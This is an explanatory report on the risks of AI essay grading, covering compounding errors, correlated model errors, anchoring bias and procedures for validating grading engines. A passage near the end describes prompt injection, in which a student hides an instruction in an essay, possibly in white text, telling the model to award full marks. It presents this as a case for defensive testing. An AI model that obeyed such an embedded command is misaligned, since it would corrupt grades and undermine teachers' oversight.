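Ranking one standard deviation higher in primary school raised pupils' test scores at ages 14 and 16 by about 0.08 standard deviations. By then the pupils had new teachers, who did not know their old rank, and on average 87% of their classmates were new. Pupils who had been top in a subject were almost 20% more likely to choose it at the end of secondary school than those who had been in the middle. *Where Do I Stand?* (Murphy, Denning and Weinhardt, 2021) links third-grade rank in Texas to later outcomes, including earnings 19 years on.

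Confidence seems to be part of the explanation. In survey data on 12,000 of the English students, those with a higher primary school rank in a subject were more confident in it at secondary school. Rank affected boys' confidence and test scores more than girls'. Pupils from poorer families (those eligible for free school meals) gained more than others from a high rank and were not harmed by a low one. In Massachusetts, by contrast, a bad label seemed to discourage some low-income students.

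A single wrong essay mark would hardly change this kind of rank. The researchers calculated the ranks themselves, and pupils had presumably learned where they stood from years of lessons with the same children. A systematic error is more worrying. If an engine repeatedly marks down one pupil's style of writing, that pupil may come to look weaker than classmates who write no better, and the teacher and pupils may come to believe it.

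### What the teacher comes to expect

A teacher who sees a low mark may expect less of the student. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes several ways this could affect the student. The teacher may give more time to other students, or change how they teach, mark or advise this one. The student may also notice the low expectation and start to share it. In each case the student's later work moves towards what the teacher expected, so the teacher appears to have been right.

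Rosenthal and Jacobson described the experiment that made this idea famous in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. In 1965 they told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had picked out certain children as likely "growth spurters", but the researchers had chosen the children at random. They reported that these children later gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates.

Other researchers soon criticized the result. According to Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect*, Thorndike found in 1968 that the children's starting scores were implausible, which could make small changes look like dramatic gains. Elashoff and Snow showed in 1971 that the main effect depended on a few extreme scores in one or two grades. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no benefit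 for the children he had named. Only slightly more than a third of the replications found an effect.

Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*. They concluded that teachers' expectations sometimes come true because the teachers hold them, but that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up over time. This counts against the idea that one wrong mark will start a long decline by lowering the teacher's expectations. But they also thought that powerful effects may occur among students from stigmatised groups. If an engine marks such a group too low, the teacher's expectations could add to the harm for the students least able to recover from it.

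The review also found that teachers' expectations may predict students' results mainly because they are accurate. Teachers usually form those expectations by reading students' work and watching students in class. A teacher who has a language model mark essays and only skims the results knows less about each student's writing, and an expectation based on the model's marks will contain the model's errors. None of these studies tested this, and much of Jussim and Harber's reassurance may depend on teachers continuing to read the work.

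Teachers' expectations have the largest effect when they receive information about a child before getting to know the child, according to Simply Psychology's account of Raudenbush's (1984) meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A wrong score in a new teacher's class list in September could therefore do more harm than the same score in March. A simple precaution is for teachers to read some of a student's work before they look at last year's automated marks.

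The label and rank studies both suggest that a result can affect students without the teacher acting on it. The secondary school teachers in England did not know the pupils' primary school ranks. In Massachusetts, how students responded to the label depended on their college plans, which teachers probably did not know. Papay and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from the students themselves, but could not rule out that parents and teachers contributed.

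### When students know that AI gave the mark

There is almost no direct evidence on how AI grades affect academic self-concept. The recent experiments measured trust, effort or opinions, often in a single session, and some dealt with written feedback instead of grades. A student who distrusts the software might ignore a low mark that would hurt if it came from a teacher. Another might take the same mark more seriously because software seems impartial. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers could give students identical marks, tell half that a teacher marked the work and half that software did, and measure self-concept some weeks later and learning after most of a school year.

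The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study from May 2026 in which language models marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Many students said they would "feel cheated" if AI marked their work, and staff worried that relying on it would weaken trust and motivation. In focus groups, however, staff and students found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of similar length. Some liked the AI feedback less once they knew that an AI had written it, so at least part of the objection is to the source.

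The models in that study also tended to give middling marks to the best and worst essays. If the Massachusetts results apply to university students, a strong student who gets one of these middling marks misses the encouragement that a top result can bring.

Smaller studies give some idea of what students object to about AI grading. *Humanizing AI Grading* (Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté, 2026) asked 27 computing students to compare human and AI feedback on a programming project, and the students worried that the AI did not understand the context of their work. *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems* (Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 228 students in South Korea, that students were less reluctant to accept AI grading if they were dissatisfied with the existing system or if the grade was favourable.

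*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) suggests that not mentioning the AI to avoid resentment can backfire. Morris and Maes gave 148 adults feedback on a coding tutorial, all of it written by the same language model, and told 50 of them that it came from a human teaching assistant. The 23 who did not believe this wrote simpler programs and spent less time on the task than people who knew their feedback came from AI. Those who did believe it spent more time on the task than people who got AI feedback after the same delay, but this difference missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance.

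Morris and Maes could not randomly assign people to believe or disbelieve, so the disbelievers may have been less engaged for other reasons, although the two groups looked alike beforehand. The participants were also paid volunteers with an average age of 37, and no grade was at stake. Still, a teacher who presents a model's mark as their own risks some students guessing that a model produced it.

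Being open with students about AI grading software increases their trust in it only slightly. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 155 students in an introductory programming course into two groups. A language model marked both groups' answers, but only one group learned how it worked, how accurate it had been on earlier students' answers, and that it was occasionally wrong. Those students rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.59 in the other group, but were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Both groups preferred immediate feedback from the software to delayed feedback from a person. They were also willing to use it to prepare for exams and, less enthusiastically, to let it grade their exams.

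Students may also explain mistakes differently depending on who made them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study in which students thought their tutor was either a human or an AI, one participant attributed a grading mistake to the limits of AI memory, and another attributed one to ordinary human error. Two comments are weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, a student who spots one AI error may also dismiss correct low marks and miss a warning that they need help.

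The most useful evidence on wrong marks from software comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), which Orgill and colleagues summarise. It measured learning, not self-concept. The researchers deliberately made an automatic grader give some wrong results. Students learned less when it marked their wrong answers as right, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake. When it marked right answers as wrong, only some students learned less, and those who didn't were probably more engaged.

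## Working out whether errors cancel out or compound

A grading error may not compound, because any step from a low mark to an easier class and another low mark can fail to happen. Compounding is easy to believe in because each step sounds plausible, but an error can also correct itself in four ordinary ways.

- Averaging: later marks dilute a wrong one, and errors in opposite directions offset each other. This fails if every mark contains the same error, and it comes too late if a decision depends on one mark.
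- New evidence: a retest or a new course lets students show what they can do. It cannot help students whom the first result kept out of the course, and it helps less if whoever makes the new judgement sees the old result first.
- The teacher's own knowledge: a teacher who has read a student's work all year may notice that a seven should have been an eight. The teacher has to keep reading the work, though, and needs the authority to change the mark.
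- Complaint: a student or parent can ask someone to look again. Many never ask, especially if the mark is too high.

### Averaging many marks

Suppose a course grade is the average of ten essay marks out of 100, and each mark is typically five points away from the reference mark. The error in the average depends on whether the ten errors are related. Let n be the number of marks, s the standard deviation of the error in each one, and r the correlation between the errors in any two marks for the same student. The standard deviation of the error in the average is then

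s√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

The formula comes from the variance of the total error. Each of the n errors adds s² to that variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of errors adds rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation.

If ten marks (n = 10) each have a typical error of 5 points (s = 5), the error in their average is 1.6 points when the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 3.7 points when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the average of ten marks is less accurate than the average of two marks with uncorrelated errors. Adding more marks barely helps, because the error cannot fall below s√r, or 3.5 points.

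| Number of marks | Error at r = 0 | Error at r = 0.2 | Error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

In a course where an A starts at 90, a student whose ten essays deserve an average of 92 should get an A. If the errors are normally distributed, the student misses it about 10% of the time when errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and about 29% of the time when r = 0.5.

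One can think of r as the share of the error variance that repeats from one piece of a student's work to the next. At r = 0.5, half of the variance comes from something the marker does every time with this student, such as marking down long sentences, and the other half is new with each essay.

A teacher who marks everything repeats errors too, but most students have several teachers and get new ones each year. Suppose five teachers mark two essays each, and errors are correlated at 0.5 between marks from the same teacher and unrelated between teachers. The average mark is typically off by 1.9 points. If one engine marks all ten essays, with the same typical error on each essay and a correlation of 0.5 between all the errors, the average is typically off by 3.7 points. An engine can therefore be as accurate as the teachers on each essay and still produce less accurate course grades.

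The formula also leaves out any error that affects every student equally, which no amount of averaging removes.

### Shared errors among language models

None of the studies below measured r across one student's essays. Most measured whether different models make the same errors on the same work, which shows whether a second model can serve as an independent check and offers some clues about r.

The closest evidence comes from *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), which compared three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 761 psychology assignments at British universities. It found that, after allowing for the human mark, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.78. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with an expected 18.8% if their errors had been independent.

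At a correlation of 0.76, averaging three marks that are each typically five points off leaves an error of 4.6 points. Three independent markers would reduce it to 2.9. This fits Corsi and colleagues' finding that the models' combined mark was not reliably more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities.

These correlations may overstate the problem. Each assignment had only one human mark, and human marks contain errors too. If an examiner wrongly gave an essay 58 and all three models correctly gave it 65, the study would count three errors in the same direction.

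Asking the same model again is even less useful. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, its marks were nearly identical each time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated runs makes a score more stable without making it more accurate.

Language models also share errors on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to essay marking because it calls for judgement. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

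*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. A school that switches to a more accurate model should get fewer wrong marks, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

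There are two reasons to expect a fairly high r when one model marks all of a student's essays. The first is writing style. Corsi and colleagues found that sentence complexity and readability helped predict the models' marks but had no detectable relationship to the human marks. Students probably keep much of their style from one essay to the next, so the resulting error would recur. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which language models picked up demographic cues from writing style alone, so this error may also follow a student's background.

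The second reason is that the models tend to give middling marks. When human markers gave two assignments marks ten points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. The combined mark was on average 11.9 points too low for first-class work and 11.6 points too high for work below 50. Errors in the human marks explain part of this, because the work with the highest human marks includes some that the examiner overrated. But a student who writes first-class essays all year would probably lose marks on most of them.

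A school can measure r itself. It needs two essays from each of about a hundred students, with the engine's mark and a careful human mark for each essay. Subtracting the human mark from the engine's gives two errors per student, and r is the correlation between those two errors across all the students. Different people should mark a student's two essays, or one person's habits will look like a repeated error by the engine.

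### Showing a marker the earlier marks

A new mark is good evidence against an old one only if the old one did not influence it. A teacher who wants comments on a student's progress might give a language model last term's marks along with the new essay. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier score affects a new one. Eight models scored 20 short texts, including summaries and creative writing, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said the text was a revision and gave a score for the previous attempt. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

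Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The most affected model's scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Two other models' average scores barely changed. In the models the researchers examined more closely, a very low earlier score had about the same effect as one just below the pass mark. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the one model and task they tried it on.

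In a separate test on company data, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections. None of this was student work, and newer models may behave differently, but leaving old marks out of the prompt is still safer.

Other students' marks can also affect a new one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had a model grade 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course. In some runs the model graded every report in one session, with all its earlier grading kept, and in others it graded each report separately. The grades differed significantly between the two methods, and students' ranks changed considerably.

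Separate grading also seemed better at identifying weak reports. It put 42% of the teaching assistants' low-graded reports in the bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% for the two versions with a history. These percentages appear to represent only five, four and three reports out of twelve, so they are weak evidence that separate grading is more accurate. The shift in grades is better established, and a teacher can avoid it by starting a new session for each essay.

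### A simple model of carry-over

A wrong mark can also change what a student learns, and averaging does not repair that. Suppose an error leaves a student's results three points below where they would otherwise have been, and 60% of any gap remains a year later. If nothing else happens, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8 after one year, 1.1 after two and 0.6 after three. (These numbers are invented, to show how the process works.)

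Suppose the error also put the student in too easy a class, where each year adds two points to the gap. After one year the gap is 60% of 3, plus 2, or 3.8 points. After two years it is 4.3, and it continues to rise towards 5.

If a share *k* of the gap survives each year and misplacement adds *a* points each year, the gap moves towards *a*/(1 − *k*), whatever the size of the original error. A student who starts with no gap but spends years in the wrong class therefore ends up with a gap close to the same 5 points.

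The gap grows at first only if misplacement adds more points in a year than fade away. In the example, 1.2 of the 3 points fade in the first year, so a yearly loss of 2 points makes the gap grow, while a yearly loss of 1 point would make it shrink slowly towards 2.5. If the school moves the student to the right class after two years, the gap falls from 4.3 points to 2.6 and then 1.5. Correcting the old mark without changing the class would not stop the yearly loss.

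Real values of k and a are hard to find, but research on grades gives some idea of them. Several findings suggest that errors fade. The pooled estimates for academic self-concept imply that only about 1% of a change in achievement returns through the student's confidence in one cycle, and the effects of teachers' expectations usually fade too. Retakes also work for some students, though only about 13% of the English students who missed a C got one by retaking within two years.

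Other effects last for years without growing. In England, missing a C reduced the share of students who started an upper-secondary course and the share who completed that level by about the same amount. The effect of primary school rank on test scores was also about the same at 14 and 16. The Israeli and Norwegian studies found differences in pay many years after the exams, but these could come from one lost university place and need not have grown over time.

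None of these studies shows one wrong grade causing a gap that widens year after year. A widening gap is most plausible where a school keeps renewing a bad placement, and colleges that place students by one short test misplace many of them.

### England's 2020 exam algorithm

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the exam boards had to award grades without exam papers. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, the exams students take at 18, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades,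 so in all but small groups the algorithm used the ranking and set the grades from other data:

1. It took the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, over the previous three years for A levels.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students had.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

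In Ofqual's worked example, 6 of a school's 89 students (6.7%) got an A* in the previous three years. A class of 30 with similar earlier results would get two A* grades. The student ranked third would get an A at best, however good they were.

Each grade therefore depended partly on the work of students who had already left the school. If a faulty engine had marked those students too low, the algorithm would have treated their low results as normal for the school and lowered the grades of later students, whose work the engine had never marked.

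Schools that were improving had a similar problem. Ofqual considered allowing for trends but decided against it because only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016. This was reasonable for schools in general but did not help students at the few that really were improving.

Ofqual tested the algorithm on results from 2019, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the algorithm placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. However, it assumed in the test that teachers would rank their students perfectly, so the grades the algorithm produced in actual use were probably less accurate.

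The method was least suited to strong students at schools with average results. According to *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, Ofqual's later report on such students, a search based on earlier exam results identified 0.4% of entries as unusual for the school. Ofqual could not tell which of these students had the wrong grade because nobody knew how they would have done in the exams, so it planned to rely on appeals.

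Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* compares the teachers' grades (CAGs) with the calculated ones and describes similar adjustments across groups. The adjustments were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and for poorer students at lower grades.

These errors had little time to compound. The A-level results came out on 13 August, and after a public outcry Ofqual apologised and let each student have the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The complaints worked because more than 270,000 A-level students were waiting for results at the same time, and because each of them already had a second grade. A student with one doubtful essay mark usually complains alone and has no second mark to fall back on. The remedy also did not correct any grade that was too high.

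### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of information such as state test scores, race and family income, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors, the main users, used the labels to decide which new students to look at first. A low test score could therefore affect how high school staff saw a student before meeting them. If old records generally cause harm that compounds, we would expect to see it here.

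Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found no sign of such harm. They compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, as other researchers did for the C grade in England. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The label may have had no effect on these students or done them slight harm, but large harm is unlikely.

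Unlike placement in an easier class, the label was meant to get a student attention first, which could mean tutoring or counselling. A wrongly low test score might even have brought a student extra help. In the carry-over model, a low score would then reduce the gap each year, whereas a bad placement adds to it.

An error in the other direction could leave a student without that help, and the system's errors differed by race. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest predictions would have reached the White students first, although the non-White students were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

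Individual data added little to the predictions once the model had information about the school and district, so one wrong test score would rarely have made much difference. This may not hold where schools differ less from one another.

Graduation rates also don't show how students felt about the label. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee, objected that "you're already labeling them."

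### When errors fade, persist or grow

| What happens to the error | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It fades | Later marks have mostly unrelated errors, and no important decision depends on the wrong one | One harsh essay mark among ten from several teachers |
| It persists | The same error recurs in later marks, or one decision closes off a route and nobody reopens it | An engine that always marks down a student's style, or a missed C that keeps a student off a course |
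| It grows | The error causes a new loss each year, and the loss is larger than the part of the gap that fades | A student who stays in too easy a class because each year's placement follows the last |

A school's choices can change which row applies. If it buys one engine for every subject, errors that used to fade may start to persist, even if the engine is as accurate as the teachers on each essay. If it decides placements afresh each year, using work marked by a teacher who hasn't seen the old scores, an error that would have grown may fade instead.

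## Testing a grading system before it is used

An error that repeats in every essay a student writes will not average out, but a school can often find it before the software marks anything that counts. To do so, people and the software mark the same essays separately, and the school studies where they differ. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down what the task measures and how the school will use the mark.
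2. Collect answers from the kind of students the software will mark, and have two people mark each answer without seeing any other mark.
3. Compare the software's marks with the people's marks, and the people's marks with each other.
4. Count the students who would end up on the other side of a cut score.
5. Repeat the comparison for each group of students whom the software might treat differently.
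6. Try unusual answers, and answers written to fool the software.
7. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the task.

Whoever tests a grading system should decide what result is good enough before seeing any marks. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the American testing organisation behind the TOEFL, gives the same advice. If the testing company and its client agree on thresholds first, neither can change them to suit the results.

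### Deciding what the task measures

Suppose a science teacher asks students to explain why plants need light. The teacher wants to know whether they understand photosynthesis, so students shouldn't lose marks for misspelling "chlorophyll". A language model with no instructions about spelling may deduct a mark for it. Unless someone has written down whether spelling counts, nobody can say whether the deduction is an error.

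The description also determines which answers belong in the test, because a model can be good at marking one skill and poor at another. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four language models mark answers from Massachusetts state tests. In maths, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the official mark 84% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so 54% of the time. In written expression, Claude Sonnet 4 did better, at 44% to GPT-5's 31%. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes a grading tool, but these results give no reason to trust one model for every skill.

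### Collecting answers that two people have marked

The answers used to test a grading system should come from the students it will grade, or from very similar students, doing the same kind of task. Results from another school are a poor substitute, as the British study described below shows.

Two people need to mark each answer because one human mark is not enough to tell whether the person or the software is wrong when they disagree. The second mark shows how far people disagree on these answers. If they disagree a great deal, the school should fix its rubric before testing any software. Neither person should see the software's mark, since anchoring would pull their marks towards it and make the software look more accurate than it is.

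The answers used to test the system must also be separate from any used to build it. This is well understood for engines trained on marked essays, but it applies equally to a teacher who tries out prompts. If the teacher tries 27 prompts on the same 50 essays and keeps the best, some of that prompt's success will be luck, and the teacher can find out how much only by testing it on new essays.

A random sample may contain very few students from a small group, so ETS suggests including extra answers from such groups and adjusting the overall figures to account for them. The same approach works for essays near a cut score and for very good or very weak ones.

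### Comparing the marks

Suppose a person and an engine mark the same 1,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. They give the same mark to 700 essays, and they differ by one point on 290 and by two points on the other 10.

**Exact agreement** is the share of answers that get the same mark from both, here 70%. **Adjacent agreement** is the share whose marks are the same or one point apart, here 99%. High adjacent agreement can be almost meaningless on a short scale. If the possible marks are 0, 1 and 2, software that gives every answer a 1 has perfect adjacent agreement. The definition also varies. On a 100-point scale, Corsi and colleagues counted marks up to three points apart as adjacent.

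**Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) allows for agreement by chance and treats large differences as more serious than small ones. The formula is

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

N is the number of possible marks, and Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which the person gave mark i and the engine gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated but the person and the engine each gave every mark as often as they actually did. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point difference. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

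Since (N − 1)² appears in both sums, it cancels. QWK is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the marks to the average squared difference expected by chance. In the example, the average squared difference is (290 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 1,000, or 0.33. If both sets of marks have the same mean and a standard deviation of one point, the average squared difference expected by chance is 2, so QWK is 1 − 0.33/2, or 0.835.

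QWK depends on how much the students' marks vary. If the marks had a standard deviation of only 0.6, the figure expected by chance would be 0.72 and QWK would fall to 0.54, even though the engine still matched the person on 700 essays and missed by one point on 290. QWK may therefore be higher in a test with a wide range of students than in a test at a single selective school, even if the marking is no more accurate.

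The **standardised mean difference** (SMD) shows whether the software is harsher or more generous than human markers overall. It is the software's average mark minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks. If the human average is 3.5, the software's average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1, the SMD is −0.1. Individual marks can still be wrong when the SMD is zero, because marks that are too high for weak essays can offset marks that are too low for strong ones.

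Testing programmes use several of these measures together. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for example, included exact agreement and QWK in its evaluation of the state's engine.

### Thresholds, old and new

In 2012, the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer published thresholds that much of the industry adopted. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) summarise them in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. The last column assumes that two people marking the 1,000 essays have a QWK of 0.85 with each other.

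| Measure | Threshold from 2012 | The example engine |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between software and a person | At least 0.70 | 0.835 |
| Drop from the QWK between two people | Less than 0.10 | 0.015 |
| SMD | Less than 0.15 in either direction | 0 |

The threshold of 0.70 was chosen because a correlation of that size means the software accounts for about half of the variation in human marks. That is a modest requirement for software that helps decide who graduates. Tian and colleagues cite the same 2012 paper for a threshold of 0.80, so a buyer should ask for the actual figures from any vendor that says its engine "meets the industry standard".

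Comparing an engine's QWK with the QWK between two people helps explain why the engine's is low. In one ETS case study, two people had a QWK of 0.85 with each other on one test question, but the engine had only 0.50 with a person, so the engine was clearly the problem. On another question, the engine's QWK was 0.63, also below 0.70, but the two people had only 0.59 with each other, so replacing the engine would not have helped much.

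ETS now says that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, and that thresholds should prompt further judgement instead of settling the decision automatically. It also favours a different measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which allows for mistakes in the human marks. Let M be the software's mark for an answer and T the average mark that a large number of trained markers would give it. Then

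PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

A PRMSE of 1 means the software always gives the average human mark, and 0 means it does no better than giving every student the same average mark.

Nobody can observe T directly, but double marking makes it possible to estimate the PRMSE. In the example, the human marks have a variance of 1. If two markers have a QWK of 0.85, about 0.15 of that variance is marker error and the other 0.85 reflects real differences between essays. The average squared gap between the engine's marks and one person's was 0.33. Subtracting the person's error of 0.15 leaves 0.18, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.18/0.85, or about 0.79.

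ETS regards software with a PRMSE above 0.95 as interchangeable with human markers for most purposes. Below 0.70, there is very little evidence that the marks measure what they should. The example engine scores between these thresholds, although it passed all three of the older tests. For engines in this range, ETS asks how much the case for the marks depends on agreement with human markers, how the marks enter the final score, and how much damage they could do.

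Two ETS case studies show how this works. In the first, a writing test with only two tasks was used for important decisions. A threshold of 0.75 seemed reasonable because a person also marked every essay and the testing programme had used a very similar model for years without problems. In the second, software alone marked several written answers on a test with limited consequences. ETS chose 0.80 for a closely related measure, partly because the engine was new and its workings were hard to explain. ETS adds that a shorter test with higher stakes might have justified 0.90 or even 0.95.

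A badly marked question affects a student's result less when the test has more questions. Casabianca and colleagues took one question from an English-language test that 11,532 students had sat. The engine marked it almost perfectly, so they added random noise to its marks until the PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.46. On the full test of 32 questions, 96.8% of students stayed in the same performance level as with human marks. On a version with 16 questions, only 90% did. An exam that consists of one essay has no other questions to reduce the effect of an error, so it needs a stricter threshold than either version.

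The measures can also give conflicting results. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both well within the 2012 limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A school that checked only one of these measures could have approved or rejected the same engine, depending on which one it chose.

### Checking the cut score

Suppose students need a 4 to pass, and on 120 of the 290 essays where the software and the person differ by one point, one gave a 3 and the other a 4. They then disagree on at least 12% of pass decisions, and on up to 13% if the ten larger differences also cross the pass mark, even though their scores are within one point of each other on 99% of essays.

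Comparing pass rates can hide disagreements between the grading engine and a human grader. If the engine fails 60 students whom the person passed and passes 60 whom the person failed, both have the same pass rate. The school needs to count the two kinds of disagreement separately because a wrong fail and a wrong pass have different consequences.

Some of the 120 disagreements will be the first marker's mistakes, so the second human marks provide a useful comparison. If the two people disagree about whether to pass 11% of the same essays, the engine agrees with a person about as often as another person would, and the bigger problem is that one mark decides the result. Experts can then settle reference marks for the disputed essays, which is much less work than re-marking all 1,000. This shows how often the engine wrongly fails a student when it and the first marker disagree, but it does not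 catch essays that both marked wrongly.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often pass decisions differ. If 12 out of 100 differ, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. With 120 out of 1,000, the range is about 10% to 14%. A single school may never have enough essays to show that an engine is safe near a pass line, and it may be simpler to have people mark the essays near that line.

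When an essay is only part of an exam, the school should also recalculate the final results using the engine's marks. ETS asks for checks on both single answers and total scores because either check alone can miss a problem. An engine may mark one question badly without changing many totals, and marking six questions slightly too harshly can add up to a fail.

### Checking groups of students

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 students speak English as a second language. The engine marks them 0.2 points lower than the human marker on average, and marks the other 800 students 0.05 points higher. The differences cancel out, so the overall SMD is zero and the test so far has shown no problem.

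The remedy is to calculate the difference separately for each group, still dividing by the standard deviation for all students. According to ETS, common limits are 0.10 or 0.15. With a standard deviation of 1, the second-language students' difference of −0.2 would be outside either limit. The groups to check depend on the school, but language background, sex, ethnicity, disability and family income are obvious choices if it has the data.

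Small groups are difficult to test. In the worked example, the margin of error for a group of 50 students is about 0.16 either way, so the measured difference could be zero even when the true difference is large enough to fail the test. With 200 students, the margin falls to about 0.08. A school with twelve students in a group can combine several years of essays or have people mark that group's work, but it should not report that it "found no bias".

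When a difference exceeds the limit, someone should read the essays and the question. In one ETS case study, two of five questions showed a difference for an ethnic group. The first difference was 0.12 for a small group, and a review found nothing wrong with the question, so ETS kept it. The second was 0.145 for a large group, and the question's wording looked potentially troublesome, so ETS left that question out of the reported scores. That was also the question on which the engine had agreed poorly with people.

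A grading system that is equally harsh on everyone is easier to correct than one that is harsher on one group. Tian and colleagues cite ETS research in which ChatGPT marked essays by Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human markers did, on a scale from 1 to 6, and essays by white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower. Adding 0.9 to every mark would correct the general harshness but leave Asian American students' marks 0.2 points below those given by human markers.

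Testers can also compare the software's marks for students from different groups whose essays received the same human mark. This comes closer to checking whether equally good work earns equal marks, but a single human mark is an unreliable measure of quality, so ETS suggests newer methods that allow for marker error. None of these comparisons can detect a bias that the software shares with the human markers. If people mark a dialect down and the software has learned to do the same, their marks will agree. Removing names and having specialists re-mark a sample can help expose some of that bias.

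### Trying unusual and manipulative answers

In a trial of Estonia's national exam, some students who were supposed to write an essay wrote only a title or a few words, and others wrote a poem or something irrelevant. A test of the grading software that includes only sensible answers won't show how it handles these. ETS asks testing programmes to check that the system recognises unusual answers and sends them for special handling.

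To test whether the software can be manipulated, the school can take some ordinary essays, change one thing in each and have the software mark both versions. Because each altered essay is compared with its original, a few dozen may be enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the software uses a language model, marking the unaltered essays twice helps show how much the marks vary when nothing has changed.

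| Change to the essay | What the mark should do |
|---|---|
| Repeat two paragraphs near the end | Stay the same or fall |
| Make the sentences longer without adding content | Barely change, unless the rubric rewards style |
| Keep the style but make the argument contradict itself | Fall |
| Substitute a good essay on another topic | Fall sharply, or the system flags the essay |
| Add a sentence telling the marker to award full marks | Stay the same or fall, and ideally the system flags the essay |

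The last change is a simple form of prompt injection, in which a student puts instructions for the model inside the essay. A language model receives both the teacher's instructions and the student's essay as text, so it may follow a command in the essay as if the teacher had written it. A student could hide the command from human readers by typing it in white. Even one success in 50 attempts would be serious, because a trick that works can spread quickly through a year group.

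### Why agreement does not show validity

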